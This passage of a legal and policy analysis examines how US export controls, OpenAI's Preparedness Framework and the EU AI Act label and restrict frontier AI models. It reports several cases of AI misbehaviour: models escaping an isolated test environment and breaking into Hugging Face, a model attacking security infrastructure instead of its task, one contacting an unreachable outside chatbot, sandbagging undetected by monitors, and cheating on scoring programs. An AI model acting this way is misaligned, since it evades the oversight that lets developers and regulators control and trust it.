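The second ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the Commerce Secretary to set controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls, including by informing a person that a licence is required. This fits an "is informed" letter well, but the power covers technology identified under the section's opening subsection, which calls for an interagency process with a period for public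 comment. Kessler told the House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none.

A challenger could therefore argue that Commerce skipped the step its power depended on. Commerce could reply that it asked for public comments on emerging technologies in 2018 and listed artificial intelligence among them. That reply is weak for a model that did not exist in 2018, although the statute doesn't say officials must identify each product separately.

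### Weights, outputs and access

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. Under the statute, an export is either sending an item out of the country or a deemed export, which requires the release of technology or source code. It isn't obvious that Anthropic has done either when a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer. Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might have been controlling.

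Export-control law applies most easily to the weights, because anyone who has them has the model. An engineer who handles the weights of Fable 5 has probably received controlled technology, and if she is a foreign national, Anthropic has probably made a deemed export. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would have allowed the public launch to continue. It would also have barred some of the company's researchers from their work, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards.

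Alternatively, Commerce could treat individual answers as exports. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer may itself be technology, and Anthropic has clearly released it. This theory avoids the difficulty over access, but it covers only dangerous answers. Lutnick did not specify in his letter which controlled items the models could help anyone build, and he restricted the models as a whole. Rozenshtein thought a complete ban on these grounds would require showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

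The broadest theory is that any use of the model by a foreigner is an export. Lutnick's order depends on this theory, but past practice goes against it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

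Commerce's best argument is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then giving access to the model amounts to giving away the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, since distillation may be much more practical than that kind of reverse engineering.

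The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available to the public. If every reply to a customer did release the model, Anthropic could argue that the exemption covered Fable 5 because it had published the model on 9 June. Mythos 5 would not qualify, because only selected partners had received it.

### Why a court could review so little

Most of these arguments would be strong under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A court applying arbitrary-and-capricious review would ask why BIS had abandoned three advisory opinions and would look in the record for evidence about the jailbreak. But 50 U.S.C. 4821 removes that kind of review by exempting functions exercised under the 2018 Act from the APA's chapter on judicial review. It also exempts them from the APA's rulemaking requirements.

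The exemption also makes *Loper Bright* less useful to a challenger, for whom it might otherwise have been the best precedent. Chief Justice Roberts based courts' duty to use their own judgment on the APA's review provisions, which section 4821 makes inapplicable. A challenger who disputes whether "release" includes access must therefore show much more than that Commerce's reading is the worse one.

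A court can still hear a claim that officials acted ultra vires, or beyond their legal powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit held that the export-control statute barred APA claims and that the company had to show Commerce had plainly violated a clear and mandatory statutory limit. The company failed to win an injunction. The Supreme Court called this kind of claim a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

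By that standard, the argument about the skipped interagency process looks stronger than the argument about access. Congress wrote the process into the statute, whereas the advisory opinions are only BIS's earlier views, which the bureau can change. A court might also agree that treating every use of a website as an export contradicts the statute's definition. But it would have to find the contradiction plain, and Rozenshtein, who criticized the order, still called its legal basis "plausible".

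Constitutional claims also remain available. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farms, and the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic received no written evidence before the shutdown and had about 90 minutes to comply, by Spencer Fane's estimate. The government would argue that an emergency justified acting first, and courts often accept that argument if a prompt hearing follows.

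Anthropic could also have claimed that the order punished it for its views, given that the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Sacks denied any link, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that harder to believe by publicly celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. A claim that releasing a model is itself protected speech would rely on the encryption cases of the 1990s.

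Anthropic had one other possible route, an appeal within the agency. Part 756 of the export regulations allows anyone directly and adversely affected by a BIS administrative action to appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days. The rule excludes some actions, such as making regulations, but it does not list "is informed" letters among them, so Anthropic could apparently have appealed. The route was unpromising because Kessler, the Under Secretary, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior, which he later defended to Congress. He could also have refused a hearing, and the controls would have stayed in force during the appeal unless he suspended them. No public record shows that Anthropic filed an appeal.

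A company could get a fuller hearing by disobeying the order than by complying, because Commerce must offer a formal hearing on the record before it imposes a civil fine under the 2018 Act. But a wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible, so a sensible executive would not disobey just to test a legal theory about cloud software.

### The Legion suit

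The only company known to have sued over the order was Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the order barred from using Fable 5. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute.

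Anthropic did not join the suit. It was still negotiating, and when The Next Web asked for comment, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, which left nothing for a judge to set aside or suspend. The case ended without a ruling on whether Commerce had the power to issue the order.

Federal courts may decide only live disputes, so a case normally becomes moot once the court can no longer grant the plaintiff any effective relief. An exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The plaintiff must show that the government's action is too short to litigate fully before it ends, and that the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. Eighteen days clearly meets the first condition, because the Supreme Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v.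 United States* (2016) that two years was too short. The second condition would have been harder for Legion, which would have needed to show that Commerce was likely to restrict another model Legion depended on. Anthropic could have met it more easily, because Lutnick had told the company in writing that he might reimpose the controls.

A related rule prevents the government from ending a case simply by stopping the conduct being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials took Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, off the No Fly List while his lawsuit was pending and declared that they would not relist him based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case was not moot, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct. Lutnick promised even less than the officials in *Fikre* did. A plaintiff would therefore have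 had a fair argument for continuing, but it would have been paying lawyers to seek a declaration about an order that no longer affected it, under a standard that plaintiffs rarely meet.

The export-control order has ended, but the threat of such controls remains. At the July hearing, Kessler was asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. That is the clearest official statement so far connecting the voluntary framework to export controls.

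### The entry for model weights and the Remote Access Security Act

Commerce once had a published rule for AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also added model weights to the list of controlled items as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A developer could tell from its training records whether a model met this threshold, without testing what the model could do. The threshold also doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards work, which was the whole subject of the dispute over Fable 5.

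In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), although commentators had often written that year as though it were already gone. The weights entry was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He did not cite the entry, and it would not have helped him much. A control on weights does not cover customers who only use the model, and relying on it would have meant reviving a rule that his department had condemned for stifling innovation.

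The Remote Access Security Act would extend Commerce's export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Lutnick acted. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't extend that far. The inference is reasonable, but it is limited because one chamber's vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

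The November rule treats remote access differently. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Because the requirement applies to shipping a physical chip, BIS does not have to claim that using a computer from abroad is itself an export. The rule also sets a numerical threshold and is open for public comment until January 2027.

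No such rule exists for models. With the weights entry gone, Commerce would have to write a new entry or send another letter to restrict the next model. In June, Mayer Brown suggested an intermediate step in which BIS, once officials know which technical features worry them, could publish those features in a temporary category on the control list so that every developer could see where the limit was.

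## OpenAI's own "Critical" label for GPT-6 Astra and the tests behind such labels

Commerce and the White House restricted other organisations' models, whereas OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules when it labelled GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. The label had no legal force of its own, but it changed how OpenAI trained Astra, when customers got it and what they could do with it.

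### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

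Each area has two levels. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attackers by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Hardened systems are those deliberately strengthened against attack.

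A High rating requires OpenAI to have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and security controls that protect the model. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The framework also requires the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version gives examples of safeguards only for High. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

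The cyber definitions contain no numbers, so "many" systems could mean five or fifty. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, meaning scores that suggest a model may have reached a defined capability level, but it makes the final finding by judging all the evidence. In one biology test, which asks a model to predict laboratory results, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.600 after taking expert advice, and Astra scored 0.528. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that choosing thresholds for three newer biology tests was difficult and that OpenAI expected to change the methods.

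### Who decides inside the company

Staff run the tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. It then recommends what to do.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

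Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected breaches of the rules. Customers, competitors and officials have no procedure for contesting a label. The chief executive has much the same combination of powers that critics objected to in the NSA director, although a board can overrule him.

OpenAI can also loosen the rules. It once said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) noted when the company rewrote the framework. The current version lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and conclude that reducing its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Safety experts disagreed about the rewrite, and some praised OpenAI for publishing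 an update at all.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict Sol's launch even though the model was rated High rather than Critical. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped their isolated environment during an internal cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

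On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although the framework has no "cannot rule out" level, the company isolated Astra's testing environments, strengthened the protection of its weights, began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools, and paused work that did not meet the new requirements.

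Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

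OpenAI announced the Critical label in *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence came from automated tests and from OpenAI's own experts, who had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI did not give a score at which the label would apply.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but held back its most advanced cyber capabilities. A small group of testers got those first, and other vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company warned that safeguards on the general version might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

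It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. The company paused some work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It described the safeguards it had built and concluded that they sufficiently minimised the risk, but it does not appear to have published a general Critical standard or the framework update it had promised beforehand. OpenAI could fairly reply that the rule only required it to specify safeguards for Astra, and its interpretation prevails because it wrote the rule.

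In November OpenAI gave the "Critical" label to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit security flaws. The company released it only to selected customers with approved access, Mehraj reported for Reuters in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI's definition of Critical is public, as are several of the benchmarks it used alongside its own. Reproducing the results in *Path to Astra* is much harder, because they came from a version with Daybreak Blue access. An ordinary customer who repeated the tests would mostly be measuring the safeguards.

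Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI thought earlier exposure to such flaws might have inflated it. On one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and found two zero-days in the process. This is better evidence, but OpenAI designed, ran and scored the test.

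The best outside evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, Elite. Irregular concluded that Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

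That finding seems to conflict with the label, whose definition requires success against hardened systems, but both results can be right. OpenAI's experts may have chosen different targets or given the model more help preparing, and "fully hardened" may mean something stricter than "hardened". In one of Irregular's successful browser attacks, the test setup had switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users have, whereas OpenAI reported getting through that layer in its own test. But a browser and an operating system are only two kinds of target, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for more before accepting that they amount to "many".

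Irregular's difficulty ratings are another reason for caution. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard and only 30% of those rated Medium, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored slightly higher on Hard. The predictions evidently did not match how difficult the challenges were for these models. A regulator that set its threshold at "solves a third of Hard challenges" would be relying on those predictions.

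Outsiders can check some evidence later. When a software maker patches a flaw, for example, they can confirm that the flaw existed and how serious it was. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. The ratings are Mozilla's rather than OpenAI's, but they don't show how much the researchers contributed, and the first Critical condition requires the model to work without human help.

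### How scoring rules can decide a label

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR's headline measure uses 50% reliability, whereas AISI's time horizon uses 80%.

A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. The tester can count that run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. The estimated horizon rises in that order, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it is 11.3, 71 or 270 hours. If an agency labelled any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid the label under the first method and receive it under the other two, even if everyone agreed on what the model did in every run.

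Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do the work, but it is less clearly right for a security label, because breaking the test's own protections may be the ability that worries officials. In OpenAI tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. An agency that counted such attempts as failures would give a model a lower danger score for attacking something it had been told to leave alone.

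ExploitBench gives a model full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts fully succeeds. A model that succeeded half the time would earn full credit on about 97% of the flaws if its attempts were independent. Astra's score of 100% therefore does not mean that it succeeded on every attempt. If a statute required a model to attack systems "reliably", applying it would require a different score, calculated from the same runs.

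### Ten attempts and a 50% threshold

Results from a small number of attempts are uncertain even when everyone accepts the scoring rule. One checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. If a law applied a security label to any model that can complete the attack at least half the time, only the later checkpoint would receive the label based on these raw scores.

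Statisticians usually express the uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10, the bottom of the range is about 7%, the rate at which a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of 10-attempt tests. The top is about 65%, the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them. For 6 successes in 10, the range is about 26% to 88%.

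Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows which side of the threshold the model is on. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score three or fewer about 17% of the time and six or more about 38% of the time. The two results are also not good evidence that the later checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints had a true rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

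More attempts narrow the interval:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Position against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% | unclear |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% | unclear |
| 9 of 30 | 30% | 15% to 49% | below |
| 66 of 110 | 60% | 50.2% to 69% | just above |

The rows for 30 and 110 attempts apply only if the observed rates stay the same, which a tester can't count on. If a model's true rate is 60%, a tester needs roughly 200 attempts for an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 50%. At a true rate of 55%, the number is closer to 800. The tester needs far fewer attempts when the true rate is well away from the threshold, about 50 at a rate of 30%. Each attempt takes a long time and a lot of computing, so an agency would probably have to decide many close cases without a firm answer.

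The agency's decision then depends on who carries the burden of proof. After ten attempts, neither checkpoint gets the label if the agency must show that the true rate is at least 50%, but both do if the developer must show that it is below 50%. Justice Blackmun relied on a similar difference in *Egan*. OpenAI took the cautious approach on 7 August, tightening its controls because it could not rule out the higher level.

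A tester can learn more from ten attempts by also recording how far the model got in each one, as AISI does when it reports the average number of steps completed. This helps to compare models, but partial progress doesn't count toward a threshold based only on complete takeovers.

Even a thousand attempts would only measure success on this one undefended network, and AISI would not say from such results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A high success rate on this network would not by itself make a model Critical under OpenAI's definitions, because both conditions refer to hardened targets.

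### Judging one's own model

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. They hold the training records, can test versions trained not to refuse dangerous requests, and can start testing months before outsiders can. Their advantage may be growing, because models are getting better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had told the model to try, so this does not show that Astra does it unprompted. But a low score is now weaker evidence of safety, particularly for a tester who sees only the model's answers.

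Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day and imposed new controls without a statute, a hearing or a letter from an official. In September, a model in training contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety procedures, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then stopped work again, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

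A company can lose money by labeling its own model dangerous, which gives it a reason to choose a lower label. OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs for Astra that were not legally required, which is some evidence that this incentive doesn't always decide the label. A high label can also help a developer, who can use it to advertise a powerful product and to justify selling the strongest version only to selected customers. There is no evidence that these benefits influenced the Astra decision.

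Self-labelling is harder to trust when a developer places a model just below a threshold, because that is where it gains most from optimistic judgments about what counts as "hardened" or how to score a run in which the model cheated. Outsiders rarely learn how close the decision was. The NSA's classified tests could provide a second opinion, but only the government and perhaps the developer would see it.

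If OpenAI refuses a security researcher access to Astra's cyber capabilities, the researcher can only ask the company to reconsider. A critic who thinks a label is too low cannot challenge it in court.

State law offers a partial check. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. A state official could therefore ask whether OpenAI had followed its published rules, which is a much narrower question than whether it had measured Astra correctly. If the rules are vague, OpenAI could easily comply with them.

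In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company then announced agreements giving four outside assessors, including METR, access to its internal models and systems. OpenAI chose the assessors. The announced terms also give them a chance to publish, but include no stated power to change a label.

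## The European Commission's systemic-risk designation

In the European Union a developer also labels its own model first, but the law specifies when. The AI Act of 2024 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", where "general-purpose" means able to perform a wide range of tasks. The label covers more than security risks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and threats to fundamental rights.

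Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a model designated as posing systemic risk can still release it, but must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market.

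### How a model gets the label

Article 51 attaches the systemic-risk label to any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Article 51* web page, updated to 27 July 2026, still lists that threshold.

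The presumption applies without any official decision. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* web page. Companies reserve computing power long before they train a model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's training compute before the main training run starts, as set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

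The Commission can also designate a model itself if the provider fails to notify, or if the Commission concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. The criteria for that conclusion, listed in Annex XIII, begin with the number of parameters (the model's weights), the size or quality of the training data and the training compute, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* shows. The rest cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and tools, and its reach. The annex presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

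The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models labelled as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Section 3 of Trump's order has no equivalent requirement.

### The compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B

For a large language model of the standard "dense" design, which uses all its parameters on every token, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

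The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens:

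6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold and matches the total Meta published. Meta also released the weights for anyone to download. The White House left such models out of its testing scheme, but the EU label applies to them.

The guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware, found by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, this gives about 5.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is 45% higher. The chips therefore probably ran well below half their peak speed.

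The difference doesn't matter here because both answers are far above the threshold, but it would matter for a model close to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25.

### What the number misses

Even with that margin, training compute is much easier to establish than a capability, because it doesn't require agreement on how many attempts to run, how hard to prompt the model or how to handle cheating. The threshold is also published in the Official Journal, whereas only those inside the government's scheme know the NSA's.

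The number is a poor guide to what a model can do, however. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the formula counts only the parameters in use, it gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it ran. If DeepSeek's own comparison is even roughly right, the presumption applied to Llama 3.1 405B but not to a more capable model.

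That result depends only on which parameters are counted. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. The European Commission avoids this problem by limiting the formula to dense models, so providers of other models have to count operations another way.

Distillation creates a further gap because a provider that trains a small model on a large model's answers need not count the computing used to train the large model. It must count the computing that produced the answers, unless they are publicly accessible. The threshold also excludes computing power spent while the model is in use, which made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests.

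The threshold is also becoming outdated. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, too many for all of them to have been among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Recital 111* web page, which gives part of the Act's preamble, says the threshold should change with technology and benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission can do both by delegated act, without a new law. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research arm published six reports on these questions in October 2025, including one on compute thresholds.

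The 10^25 threshold is therefore a reasonable trigger for reviewing a model, but a poor basis for a final decision. The Act mostly uses it as a trigger, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold and providers of models above it can contest the classification.

### Arguing against the label

A provider that wants to rebut the presumption that its model presents systemic risk must send its arguments with its notification. It has to demonstrate that the model, exceptionally, presents no such risk, usually by showing that it is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and will consider whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider carries the burden of proof, so a model with an ambiguous score, such as three successes in ten, remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

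The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the designation. In its view, a model with good safeguards still presents the risk, and the provider can use them only to show that it is managing that risk. Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether Fable 5's classifiers worked. Under the Commission's approach, the answer would have strongly affected what Anthropic had to do next, but not the designation itself.

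Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the non-confidential parts of the file. The final decision must include reasons. These protections go far beyond what Anthropic received in June. But the provider's duties continue in the meantime, and if its arguments succeed, they end only when the Commission notifies it.

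A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request reassessment six months after the decision if it gives detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model qualified by crossing the compute threshold, even after newer models have far surpassed it.

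### The scientific panel

The Act gives independent experts a formal role in the process through a scientific panel. The panel has 60 members and met before enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times. One member is Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who has become prominent for warning about the technology's dangers.

Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the label. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and must describe the facts and give reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider.

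Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* says that the scientific panel's alerts are meant to make the AI Office aware of models that should possibly be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 doesn't quite fit that purpose, because it lets the Commission designate a model after an alert about a concrete risk but omits alerts that a model meets the classification criteria. The omission should matter little, since the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

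An alert from the panel allows the Commission to act but does not require it to. The panel therefore has less power than a tribunal, but more standing than outside evaluators have under the American order. The panel's reasons for an alert could also matter later in court.

### How the EU courts would review a label

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, normally within about two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A designation can be challenged this way because it creates legal duties, which the NSA director's label does not. The compute presumption takes effect without a decision, so a provider above the threshold would first have to submit arguments and have the Commission reject them. Customers such as Legion would find it hard to sue, because they would have to show that the decision concerned them directly and individually.

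On complex technical questions, the court checks whether the Commission got the facts right, followed the procedure, gave reasons and avoided a "manifest error", meaning one serious enough to make its assessment implausible. It does not decide for itself whether the model deserves the systemic-risk label. This standard is close to American arbitrary-and-capricious review. Two judgments show why it can still be demanding.

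*Technische Universität München* (1991) concerned a German university that had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused, on the advice of a group of experts, because it thought European industry made an equivalent instrument. The Court of Justice held that procedural guarantees matter even more where officials have discretion. Officials must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Commission failed on all of these. Nothing showed that its experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, including chemistry and biology, or had consulted anyone who did. An AI provider could likewise ask whether the people who judged its model's hacking ability knew that field or had consulted someone who did.

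In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission had blocked a packaging company from buying a maker of bottling equipment, predicting that it would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for plastic bottles. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had a margin of discretion but said judges must check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", includes everything needed to assess the situation, and can support the conclusion. The Court ruled against the Commission and thought that good evidence was especially important because the predicted chain of events was long and uncertain. Justice Blackmun in *Egan*, by contrast, had treated the difficulty of prediction as a reason for outsiders not to intervene.

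Under this test, a Commission that relied on three takeovers of an undefended network would have to address the developer's forty failed attempts against a defended one. *Tetra Laval* was a competition case, though, and judges may give the Commission more discretion on public safety. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though a scientific committee had found the evidence insufficient. But it required institutions that depart from expert advice to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the advice. If the Commission labelled a model that the panel thought harmless, the provider would surely cite that requirement.

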